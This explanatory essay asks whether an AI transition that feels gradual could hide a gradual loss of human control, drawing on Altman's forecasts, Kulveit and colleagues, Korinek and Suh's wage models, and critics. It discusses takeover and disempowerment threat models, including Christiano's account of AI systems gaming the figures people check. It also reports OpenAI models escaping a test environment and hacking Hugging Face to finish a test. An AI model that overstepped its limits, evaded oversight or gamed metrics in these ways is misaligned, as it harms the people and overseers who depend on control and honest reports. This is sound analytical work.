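# An AI Transition That Feels Gradual, and the Gradual Loss of Human Control

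## The prediction of a gradual transition and the worry about it

Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is trying to build it, and its leaders have predicted more than once that the change will not feel like much of a break. They expect daily life to stay recognisable and each new ability to seem ordinary soon after it arrives. In this experience, called felt continuity, each month of the AI transition feels much like the last, however large the total change.

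Critics can accept that the AI transition will feel gradual and still worry about it. They fear gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose the ability to steer the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in running these. The more familiar fear is an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems quickly seize power against human wishes. Gradual disempowerment requires no seizure of power, so there may be no day on which people see it happen. The idea began among specialists, but by October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) had brought it to a general audience, quoting one researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

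### Altman's essay and what he has said since

The best-known version of the prediction is Sam Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025. (The singularity is the point at which AI-driven change outruns people's ability to follow it.) Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the takeoff had started and that the world was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He thought the rest would probably feel "impressive but manageable" to live through, because people get used to each advance and soon expect more. People who marvelled that AI could write a beautiful paragraph were soon asking when it would write a beautiful novel, and those who marvelled that it could write a small computer program were asking when it could create a whole company.

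Altman expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families and swimming in lakes, but he also expects the decade to be "wildly different" from any earlier time in other important ways. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He thinks a new social contract probably won't arrive all at once, but that after a few decades "the gradual changes will have amounted to something big". He and his critics agree that the total change will be large and that it will feel gentle as it happens.

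He compares the process to an exponential curve, which "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards" but is in fact smooth. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose a measure of AI ability doubles every six months. It then grows by about 12 per cent in any given month, and by a factor of about a thousand over five years. Someone who compares each month only with the month before meets the same 12 per cent every time, in the first year and in the fifth. No month stands out as the one in which to be alarmed. (The curve describes AI, of course. Nothing in it guarantees that the effects on jobs or governments will be smooth too.)

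In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz responds line by line to Altman's essay and objects to its standard of normality. People loved their families and played games in 1000 BCE, so a decade could meet that standard and still be unrecognisable in every other respect. He also doubts that people have got used to AI at all. He thinks they mostly ignore it because they are busy, and tell themselves they are used to it so that they can get on with the day. If he is right, the transition feels continuous partly because people aren't paying attention, which is a weaker reason for confidence than adaptation would be. He also thinks Altman's claim that people can adapt to almost anything fails in the cases that matter, since nobody adapts to being killed or to competing with something sufficiently more capable.

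OpenAI repeated the prediction in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025). It expected day-to-day life to "still feel surprisingly constant" despite rapid progress, because the way people live has a lot of inertia. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki compared AI with the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. They wrote that electricity did not transform every household overnight and that the wonder of light at night "probably wore off pretty fast". They added that automating everything would be dangerous.

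In July 2026 Altman announced that "we're now, like, in the singularity" and called it hugely positive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was saying the world was only on the eve of the singularity, so he uses the word loosely. The more important change was in what he said about control. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want AI companies to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A week later, on a podcast, Altman said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement (AI building better versions of itself) would go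 well for people was "not super-high", and he wanted limits on how fast and how far it may go (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

On the same podcast he asked, "What is our day-to-day life going to be like?", a question he had answered with some assurance eighteen months before. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the passage. *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (凤凰网, 2026), an edited Chinese transcript, also has him saying that the oddest part of living through this period is how strange his sense of time has become, and that he feels this more strongly than any other change in his life. This is the impression of one man who heads a leading laboratory, and people far from the industry may not share it, but it is hard to reconcile with "manageable". Altman still seems to think that ordinary life changes slowly, but he is less reassuring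 about it than he was.

### Three speeds

Part of the trouble is that "gradual" can describe how fast AI improves, how fast human control over events changes, or how fast life seems to change to the people living it. Writers on both sides shift between these meanings, but one kind of change can be gradual while another is fast.

AI can improve quickly while daily life seems to change little. OpenAI gives the example of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. People had talked about this milestone for decades, but OpenAI observed that life went on much as before when AI reached it. Meanwhile, over a few years, the software tasks that AI could complete grew from ones that take a person seconds to ones that take more than an hour.

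Control can also change more slowly than AI does. A more capable model does not change who decides until people delegate to it, which means letting it take decisions or actions that a person used to take, and people are slow to do so. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Altman expected it to upend the software industry quickly. In August 2026 he admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of businesses and people. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, reports that he has Codex, his company's AI agent, but still opens his email, copies and pastes, and keeps to-do lists as he has for twenty years. TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026) reports his remarks alongside a survey in which almost 49 per cent of US adults used AI chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. That is fast growth by most standards, but about half of adults still did not use them.

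Critics worry that control could shift away from humans while life seems the same. Mowshowitz uses chess as a small example of this to argue against Altman's idea that people will merge with AI. At first humans beat the machines. Then the machines beat humans, though for a while a human and a machine together could beat a machine alone. Eventually the human partner stopped adding anything. People still play chess against each other much as before, and they train with the programs, but no human has a useful say in the strongest play. This does no harm in chess because people value the game for being human, but that would not protect a ministry or a bank.

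### The worry, step by step

The argument that felt continuity is dangerous uses two more terms. Oversight means people checking what an AI system does, with the power to stop or correct it. A warning shot is an alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that could move people to act. In a possible example from July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, looking for material to complete the test, according to ABC News.

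Put as a chain, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each act of delegation is small and useful. An office lets an AI system draft its letters, then send the routine ones, then decide which letters are routine. Records of how people really use AI bear on this, because they can show how much people hand over and whether the amount is growing.
2. People judge each act against last month and not against the starting point, a habit that goes by the name of shifting baseline. Psychological studies of whether people notice slow change bear on it, and so do surveys that ask the public about the whole direction of AI.
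3. Oversight declines. A system that has been right a hundred times gets a quicker look the next time. Experiments can test this directly, by planting errors in an AI system's work and counting how many people catch.
4. No single event forces a decision. The evidence here is the history of warning shots: whether they have come, and what governments and companies did afterwards.
5. By the time people see the total, going back costs too much. The staff who knew the work have left, and any firm or country that reverses alone loses to those that don't. The support for this is mostly theoretical, with some help from records of dependence on AI, since nobody can observe an irreversible loss in advance.

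Each act of delegation in the chain can be sensible on its own terms, and no step requires a malicious AI system or a foolish person. Altman has said that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), and the chain is one account of how it could happen by accident.

The conclusion needs all five steps, however, so a critic has to refute only one. If people keep checking, they will see problems while they are small. If a warning shot comes and people act on it, they will make the missing decision. And if delegation stays easy to undo, society can still change its mind, even if late. Supporters of releasing AI in stages, including Altman, base their case on these possibilities. According to 虎嗅网, he argued in the August interview that real deployment, incident reports and continual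 revision make AI safer than trying to work out its effects in a laboratory, and he cited the experience of a billion ChatGPT users.

One reply to him is about time. On the December podcast, one of the hosts, a self-described accelerationist, pointed out that with every technology since fire people had had time to soften the bad effects and make the most of the good ones, and that this time they may not, as 凤凰网 reports. The other reply is about judgment. Learning from mistakes depends on a society that can still recognise when its systems have stopped serving it, and the forum essay *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the possibility that this capacity has already fallen too far. That is more a suspicion than a finding, but the case for learning by doing assumes that society still has this capacity.

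### The frog

People who make this argument often use the story of the boiling frog. In the story, a frog dropped into boiling water jumps out, but a frog put in tepid water that is slowly heated stays until it cooks. Speakers have used it to warn against détente with the Soviet Union, neglect of the climate and the erosion of civil liberties.

The story of the boiling frog has experiments behind it. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz, looking for the location of the soul, heated frogs from 17.5 °C to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog without a brain stayed in the water, while an intact frog tried to get out when the water reached 25 °C. In 1872 Heinzmann warmed the water far more slowly, from about 21 °C to 37.5 °C over 90 minutes, and reported that a normal frog made no attempt to escape. Carl Fratscher got the same result in 1875 with even slower heating. But when he enlarged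 the flame partway through another trial, the frog became agitated and tried to leave. In 1888 the American biologist William Sedgwick concluded that the results differed because the water had been heated at different rates.

Later biologists reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist who spent much of his career studying how amphibians cope with heat, said that when the water warms by about one degree a minute, the frog grows more and more active and eventually jumps out if it can. In 2018 a team in São Paulo warmed bullfrogs in a dry container at rates between 0.17 and 0.87 degrees a minute, a range that includes Heinzmann's. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, but eight of the 15 severely dehydrated ones stayed and died. Fratscher's slowest trials fall just outside the range tested in 2018, so there is still a little room to defend the legend, but a healthy frog leaves the warming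 water.

These experiments are not evidence about people, because frogs have no institutions or competitors and do not heat the water themselves. They do help to frame a question about people. The healthy bullfrogs in São Paulo left at the same average body temperature, about 36 °C, however fast the heat rose, so they responded to the level of heat. Heinzmann believed that his frogs responded only to the rate of heating. Only studies of people can show whether they judge AI by how far things have moved or only by how fast they are moving. Hutchison's proviso, "if it can", also matters, because the last step in the argument is that by the time people want to get out, they may no longer be able to.

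## How human influence could shrink without a sudden break

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives the fullest account of how people could lose the means to regain control. It argues that this loss could be permanent even if AI improves only in small steps.

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues' argument has six claims, two of them about the present. The first is that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that this will continue. They call this alignment, a word AI researchers usually keep for AI systems, and they don't mean that societies are just. The second is that institutions stay aligned for two reasons. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or choosing what to buy. Implicit alignment comes from institutions' need for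 people. Factories need workers and armies need soldiers, so an institution that treats people badly enough stops working. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

The remaining four claims concern what happens as AI takes over the work. First, institutions need people less, so implicit alignment weakens, and explicit alignment weakens with it. People lose leverage, since a strike hurts an employer who has nobody else to do the job and a boycott hurts a company that depends on those customers. Second, some institutions already reward things that are bad for people, and AI systems could pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. Third, problems in one institution spread to others, since money buys political influence and political influence makes money. Finally, if the economy, culture and the state all drift away from human interests together, people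 lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps in time to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on implicit alignment. If votes and laws alone could keep institutions aligned with human interests, losing implicit alignment would matter much less.

### Coffee, oil and a moody chatbot

Pay for work has made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which a customer can buy because they have earned the money and because farmers, shippers and baristas all work for reasons of their own, without having to care about the customer. If AI does most of the work, wages stop being the main way people get money, and businesses have less reason to make what people want.

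Firms have strong reasons to hand work and decisions to AI. Those that keep people checking every decision will be slower than those that don't. A company can copy an AI system but not a trained worker. Employers owe workers a minimum wage, safe conditions and social contributions, but owe AI systems almost nothing. When people expect machines to take over a job, fewer train for it and fewer firms pay for the training, which leaves a shortage of workers that machines can fill. Because expectation alone can cause this shortage, the shift can begin before any machine is good enough to do the job.

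Governments need their citizens to earn money, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to win people schooling and the vote. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. By contrast, the government of a rentier state, such as one that lives on oil revenue, needs little from most of its citizens. They therefore have less hold over it, and it can afford to keep the elite and the army loyal. An ordinary country could drift the same way if AI companies came to pay most of its taxes.

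Police and soldiers are another check on a government because they can refuse orders, and because it can't go too far against the groups it recruits them from. An automated force would remove that check, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it began.

Most of the theory has no historical record to test it against. The oil comparison provides one, but the record is mixed. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one. It isn't a full test of the theory, because it still taxes its people heavily and needs them to work. Its example suggests that institutions built while a state needed its citizens can survive some fall in that need, but nobody knows how much.

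The claim about culture is that harmful ideas have so far had a natural limit. An ideology spreads through people, so one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read could keep an idea going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody, defensive and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. Models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues grant that Sydney did little harm. It is also a weak example, because people who found Sydney fascinating did much of the spreading.

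### Living well with less say

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose their share of influence while living well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

Relative disempowerment could look like a golden age. The economy grows quickly, and people live on investments, redistribution or a universal basic income. Labour's share of output falls towards zero, AI systems make more of the decisions, and eventually most economic activity serves AI operations that have nothing to do with human wants. Government may improve as well, with less crime, less petty corruption and better services. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Citizens who judged by their own lives would have reason to be pleased at every stage, and they could still love their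 families and swim in lakes, as Altman forecasts.

Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America as a comparison for culture. Many Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and reach more people than ever, yet their cultures remain marginal within the states around them. The comparison fits the outcome better than the process, because those peoples lost power through conquest and dispossession and knew it was happening.

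Absolute disempowerment could follow if AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or if suppliers stopped making things that only humans need. Necessities would become expensive while entertainment became almost free. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. They describe how relative disempowerment could become absolute, but don't estimate when this might happen or how likely it is. Much depends on whether people who still owned a lot could keep it. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that the English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, though, so their fate looks more like relative disempowerment than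 absolute.

### Why noticing might not be enough

Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that people would see all this happening and stop it, and they answer, "Not necessarily". Their reasons are more about how hard the process would be to stop than how hard it would be to notice.

Companies can influence both the governments that regulate them and the public opinion that restrains those governments, so a healthy institution may not correct a failing one. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. As AI companies grow richer, they will have more money to spend in the same way.

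Solving a problem in one part of society can also weaken human influence in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government responds by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money instead of funding it through their taxes. This would break the old link between taxation and representation just when the government has least need of its citizens. Similarly, if people ask the state to protect them from manipulation by AI, they give officials power over what everyone may say and hear.

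Competition puts anyone who limits their use of AI while others don't at a disadvantage, so Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies could become the ones whose people have the least say. A population could understand all of this and still fail to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues think some of the harms will be hard to recognise in advance, and ignorance would speed the process up, but their argument doesn't depend on people being unaware.

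### The wage that rises before it collapses

Kulveit and colleagues' strongest argument that alarm could come late concerns wages. They include a chart in which wages grow as AI takes over human tasks, then collapse before it has taken them all. The chart simplifies simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh (2024) in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task a person can.

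Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that before the industrial revolution, land was scarce and labor was plentiful, so most people earned only enough to survive. Then machines multiplied, labor became scarce instead, and wages in rich countries rose about twentyfold along with output. In his account, machines that could do any human job would end that scarcity, because firms could always build more of them.

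Korinek and Suh's model breaks all work into tiny tasks, which differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. Machines or people can do the tasks below a threshold that rises over time, and only people can do those above it. The tasks complement one another, so an economy that is short of one kind of work can't easily make up for it with more of another. Automation raises wages by putting plentiful machines to work on more tasks, which increases output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also lowers wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes their labor less scarce. Wages rise on balance while many human tasks remain, and fall when few do.

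Labour is no longer scarce at all once the automated share of tasks reaches K / (K + L), where K is the stock of capital, including machines, and L is the supply of labour. Past that point, some people do the same tasks as machines and can't earn more than a machine does.

The simulations start with 60.8 per cent of tasks automated, L = 1 and K = 4.6, values the economists chose so that workers receive 66 per cent of output. The tipping point therefore begins at 82 per cent of tasks and moves up as the economy adds capital. With the model's other settings, the wage before the tipping point works out as

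w = 0.5 × (1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

where Φ is the automated share. At the start this gives a wage of about 1.40. Past the tipping point the wage is 0.5, which is 64 per cent lower.

Korinek and Suh run four scenarios.

| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks beyond them shrinks by 1 per cent a year but never reaches zero | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
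| Baseline AGI | Everything, after 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything, after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all | Collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

The dates are assumptions. Korinek and Suh took the 20-year and 5-year timelines from a guess that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. The baseline scenario adds a path for automation and wages over time. The automated share rises in a straight line, by about two percentage points a year, but the wage does not follow a straight line.

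To measure the harm from automating too fast, the economists add an imaginary planner who cares only about raising wages and can slow automation. For the first 14 years the planner does nothing, because slowing down would not help workers. By the end of that period, machines can do about 88 per cent of tasks. The planner then holds automation back and wages keep growing, while without a planner they collapse.

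The drop is steeper in a separate calculation by Korinek and Suh, which assumes ten units of capital for each unit of labour and tasks that are harder to substitute for one another. Wages peak when machines do about 83 per cent of tasks, at nearly seven times their level before any automation. By the time machines do 91 per cent of tasks, wages have fallen about 85 per cent from that peak, back to where they started.

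Wages stay good until late because the last human tasks are bottlenecks. High pay then reflects how badly the economy still needs those tasks, not how soon machines will be able to do them. Labour's share of output, one of the figures Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, would give an earlier warning. In the baseline scenario, holding that share at 66 per cent would require capital to grow sevenfold in ten years. That is more than 20 per cent a year, faster growth than this economy achieves even after full automation, so the share falls while pay is still rising. Korinek's list of signs that AGI is near (research advances, new products, use across the economy and financial markets) does not include wages.

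In the model, the planner's 14 years of inaction do workers no harm, but only if someone can still slow the transition in year 14. The model assumes the planner can. If that assumption is wrong, a transition that feels gradual would be ruinous.

The final fall in wages is also abrupt. A drop of this size within a few years would be one of the most severe economic shocks in memory, and everyone would notice it. The wage path therefore supports the claim that alarm comes late, but not that it never comes. Wages also don't measure influence. Korinek and Suh model everyone as a single household that both works and owns the capital, so its total income keeps rising while its wage collapses. The model doesn't address who would own the capital in reality, or whether people without jobs could keep their political influence.

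### Two other slow routes to disaster

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh also describes a gradual decline, but one that ends in a crash. Her "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller harms build up first, whereas most writing on AI catastrophe assumes a single decisive event. AI systems spread false information, help criminals attack computer networks, put people out of work and make surveillance cheap. Society could survive any one of these harms, but together they weaken markets, democratic institutions and trust. Eventually a shock that a healthy society would have withstood sets off failures that worsen one another until the collapse is irreversible.

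Kasirzadeh calls this a boiling-frog scenario, but it doesn't require people to be as unaware as the phrase suggests. People already know about every harm on her list, and whole research fields study them, but they fail to consider the combined effect. Experts tend to treat these harms as ethical issues and reserve the word "existential" for superintelligence. Hinton, for example, has said that his worries differ from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, whose concerns he did not consider "existentially serious". Life also gets visibly worse in Kasirzadeh's scenario, whereas in relative disempowerment it may get better. Her version should therefore give people more cause for alarm and more time to act on it.

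By contrast, an older account by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, depends more than any of the others on people not noticing. He thinks the stock image of a malicious AI that surprises its makers is probably wrong. In the first half of his story, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". For example, a police force could use AI to bring down recorded crime either by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report, and the chart would look the same. The figures people would check for signs of trouble are the ones the AI systems are working to improve.

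The second half of his story depends on it less. In it, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, and these can come to dominate a system and cause a sudden breakdown. In later remarks, Christiano also leaned towards the view that people would be unable to act. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said he expected very few humans to understand the most important domains. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he argued that humans would eventually be unable to undo the changes, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, by which he meant AI systems, would not want them undone.

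### Would people really put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that all the feedback in the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh makes things worse, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He finds that hard to reconcile with history. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens today are skilled professionals who may be better placed to organise, and screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on its use.

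Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough people believe that AI will take their livelihoods, they may force a change of course before it does. He calls this a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the mere approach of powerful AI. He also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that disempowerment would be global, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI and protect workers so differently.

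Part of this criticism does not address the argument Kulveit and colleagues make. They discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and revolution, and argue that AI weakens all of them by making people less necessary. Past examples of successful resistance do not answer the claim that it succeeded because employers and governments needed people. The Luddites are also a weak example for the critics. They resisted fiercely, but the looms stayed in use and, as Jedlička acknowledges, the effect was short-lived.

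His argument about timing is stronger. People still have leverage now, and if they use it early, the scenario never starts. The wage path makes an early response less likely, since average pay gives no cause for anger until late. But when Korinek and Suh give workers different skills, automation reaches them at different times, and those it has not yet reached earn more than ever. Workers who lose out early could warn others while average pay still looks healthy, but they might also be outvoted by a majority who are doing well.

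Jedlička concedes that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks, and that humanity's past escapes from dangerous technologies may reflect survivorship bias. The transition could even feel gradual for a long time before popular unrest suddenly breaks out. His alternative to quiet disempowerment is often open conflict, not the gentle transition that Altman describes.

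Schubert (2016) makes a broader form of the objection in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, arguing that forecasters underrate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see. Marx expected the ruling classes to do nothing to avert revolution, and others expected resources to run out or computers to fail at the turn of the millennium, but people acted and these disasters did not happen. Schubert thinks forecasters make this mistake because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and because they confuse predicting a disaster with warning of what will happen if nobody acts.

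Schubert argues that people are too pessimistic on average, but he accepts that they sometimes do sleepwalk into disaster. Readers of his post gave examples, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. One reader noted that settling the question would require a representative sample of past warnings, which would be hard to gather.

Schubert's post lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely: the disaster arrives too fast, is hard to observe, or is visible but less pressing than everyday concerns; conflicts or free-riding are hard to overcome; or the problem turns out to be technically harder than expected. A gradual loss of influence is slow by definition, which makes sleepwalking less likely. But it is hard to observe, it competes with everyday concerns while people are living well, and any country that holds back alone loses out while others gain. So although Schubert's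 general point supports the optimists, the list supports Kulveit and colleagues.

Schubert cautions that an optimistic forecast can defeat itself by persuading people that they don't need to act, just as a pessimistic one can by prompting them to act. This applies to forecasts of gradual, manageable change, which are safer to rely on when most people doubt them.

### The economists' other outcomes

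The wage collapse is not economically inevitable, and Korinek and Suh themselves make the best case against it. In their business-as-usual scenario, there is always enough work that machines can't do, and wages rise forever. In their scenario with a sudden bout of automation, wages fall, then recover as capital grows and labour becomes scarce again. Jedlička finds this kind of reversal missing from the gradual scenarios, and here it happens without protest.

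Workers do better in two further variations. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so fast that all incomes, including wages, rise steeply even though labour's share of output shrinks. A society may also decide to reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even after machines could do all work. But they warn that people may stop insisting on human judges once AI systems are demonstrably fairer.

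In a harsher variation, growth also depends on something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Wages then peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

These results concern income, so they address only part of the worry. Research that made everyone rich would not change relative disempowerment and might make it harder to notice. Nostalgic jobs are more relevant, because a country that reserved its courts and parliament for humans would also keep some of the implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing.

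### What evidence would decide

Both sides accept that people have leverage today and that AI could reduce it. They disagree about whether people will use that leverage in time, which is partly an empirical question. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, resistance should fail first where AI has replaced the most people. Strikes should succeed less often in heavily automated industries than elsewhere, and governments that draw more of their revenue from AI companies should become less responsive to voters. If Jedlička is right, backlash should arrive early and change how companies use AI, and countries should diverge further. Most of these predictions cannot be tested yet, because few industries are automated enough and no government draws enough of its revenue from AI companies.

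The most important test is whether people can take back what they have handed over to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish disempowerment. People may delegate a great deal and still have the right to decide, the means to replace the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must also show how people would lose these. Heavy use of AI is therefore only weak evidence of disempowerment. It would be much stronger evidence if a ministry tried to return a function to its staff and found that nobody still knew how to do the work. If the staff took the function back within a month, that would be similarly strong evidence against disempowerment.

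## What a smooth experience can and cannot tell us

Few people will watch a ministry try to take its work back from an AI system, but nearly everyone can observe their own life, and for many it has gone on much as before. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026) describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" and finds the process boring. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on what else could have produced the same experience.

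### How much the feeling proves

An experience supports one explanation over another only if it was more likely under the first. Bayes' rule makes this exact. It multiplies how strongly a person believed each explanation beforehand by the chance of the experience if that explanation is true, then rescales the products to add up to 100 per cent.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose AI is on one of three paths: a benign one where people stay in charge, gradual disempowerment, or an abrupt takeover.

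| Path | Belief beforehand | Chance that life feels smooth so far | Product | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 54% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 30% | 0.9 | 0.27 | 32% |
| Abrupt takeover | 20% | 0.6 | 0.12 | 14% |

A benign path would very probably have felt smooth so far, apart from perhaps a rough patch. The estimate is the same for gradual disempowerment, because people who live well while losing influence would notice little. For a path to takeover, the estimated probability of a smooth experience so far is 0.6, on the guess that AI systems heading towards one would often have caused visible trouble first.

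So a smooth life is slight evidence against a takeover, but it doesn't help us tell a benign path from a slow loss of control. The odds between those two were five to three before and still are. Both percentages rose only because the probability of a takeover fell by nearly six points.

All of these figures can be disputed. In Kasirzadeh's version of slow loss, markets and politics get visibly worse, so its chance of feeling smooth might be 0.7. The probability of slow loss then falls to 27 per cent, and that of the benign path rises to 58. People often tell Mowshowitz that the singularity hasn't hit hard yet, so the fear of a hard landing has no support. He replies, "That doesn't bear on the question at all." In the example, this amounts to giving the takeover a 0.9 chance of feeling smooth as well, so a smooth experience would not change anyone's beliefs.

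Most of the disagreement about AI comes from different starting beliefs, which a transition that feels gradual barely changes. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a "responsible" scepticism that starts from the principle that crazy things rarely happen. Someone who gives the benign path a 90 per cent chance and each of the other two 5 per cent would move only to about 92, 5 and 3 per cent if the transition feels gradual.

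Applying the rule again after every quiet month would be a mistake, because the months aren't independent. If AI systems are dangerous only above some level of ability, every month below that level will be quiet, so the twelfth quiet month adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Yet twelve rounds of the rule would lower the estimated chance of a takeover from 20 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

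We need some other observation to distinguish the benign path from the slow loss of control. Suppose we saw that institutions that tried to take work back from AI usually could, and that this is three times as likely on the benign path (0.6 against 0.2, again invented numbers). Seeing it would move the odds of the benign path from 5:3 to 5:1, a larger shift than years of ordinary life would produce.

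### Why a steady rise may never raise an alarm

The feeling of smoothness may also come partly from the way people measure change. A second illustrative example puts numbers on the shifting baseline.

Suppose that the share of an institution's decisions that AI takes without human review rises by *r* percentage points a month. People compare today's share with its average over the last *m* months, and they react only if the gap reaches *θ* points. Last month's share was *r* points lower than today's, the month before that 2*r* points lower, and so on back to *mr*. Averaging these differences gives

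perceived gap = r(m + 1)/2

The formula does not include the number of months since the rise began. With a rise of 1 point a month, a memory of 12 months and a threshold of 10 points, the gap stays at 6.5 points after the first year. No alarm sounds, even though the share climbs 60 points in five years. People who remembered the starting point would have reacted in month 10.

Every row of the table uses the same 12-month memory and 10-point threshold, but the rise varies. In the first three rows, the share was steady before the rise began.

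| Rise in the unreviewed share | Alarm if people remember the start | Alarm if people compare with the last 12 months | How far the share has risen by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point a month | Month 10 | Never | 60 points after five years |
| 1.5 points a month | Month 7 | Never | 90 points after five years |
| 2 points a month | Month 5 | Month 7 | 14 points |
| Doubling every six months from 1 per cent | Month 21 | Month 27 | About 22 points |

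Above about 1.5 points a month, the moving baseline also triggers the alarm. Oddly, the slower change does more damage. A rise of 2 points a month stops at 14 points if people act on the alarm, but a rise of 1.5 points a month continues until people review hardly any decisions. Heinzmann believed his frogs responded to heat in this way.

The doubling row is closer to the smooth exponential curve that Altman describes, and there the moving baseline detects the change only six months later than a fixed one. An accelerating change eventually becomes detectable, but it then leaves less time to respond, since the share would reach 45 per cent within another six months.

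This result depends on how long people remember. If they averaged over 19 months instead of 12, they would react to the 1-point rise in month 19. In a real office, staff turnover would shorten the memory, because new employees take the arrangements they find on their first day as normal. The formula assumes that people reset their baselines in this way, which experiments would have to test.

The example also leaves out most of what societies use to notice slow change. Statistical offices publish series with fixed starting points, so people don't have to remember earlier levels. Journalists go back to old promises. In a country with a four-year electoral cycle, an opposition candidate has good reason to compare today with the last election, and in the example could point to a 48-point rise. Any one of these could restore the fixed baseline and the alarm in month 10.

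They can do so only if somebody records the right number. Governments count jobs and wages, but no statistical office counts the decisions that AI takes without review. The AI companies hold some of the figures. Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took AI agents four to eight hours among its own research staff still needed a person to step in at least once. This figure is close to the quantity in the example, and a company that published it every quarter would give the public a fixed baseline. In November 2025, OpenAI recommended that AI laboratories and governments report continually on the effects of AI, because predictions about jobs, for instance, had gone badly.

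### Learning by releasing

The best case for reassurance depends on what people can do with the time that gradual change gives them, not on how the change feels. AI companies make this case for iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps so that society can learn and adjust between releases.

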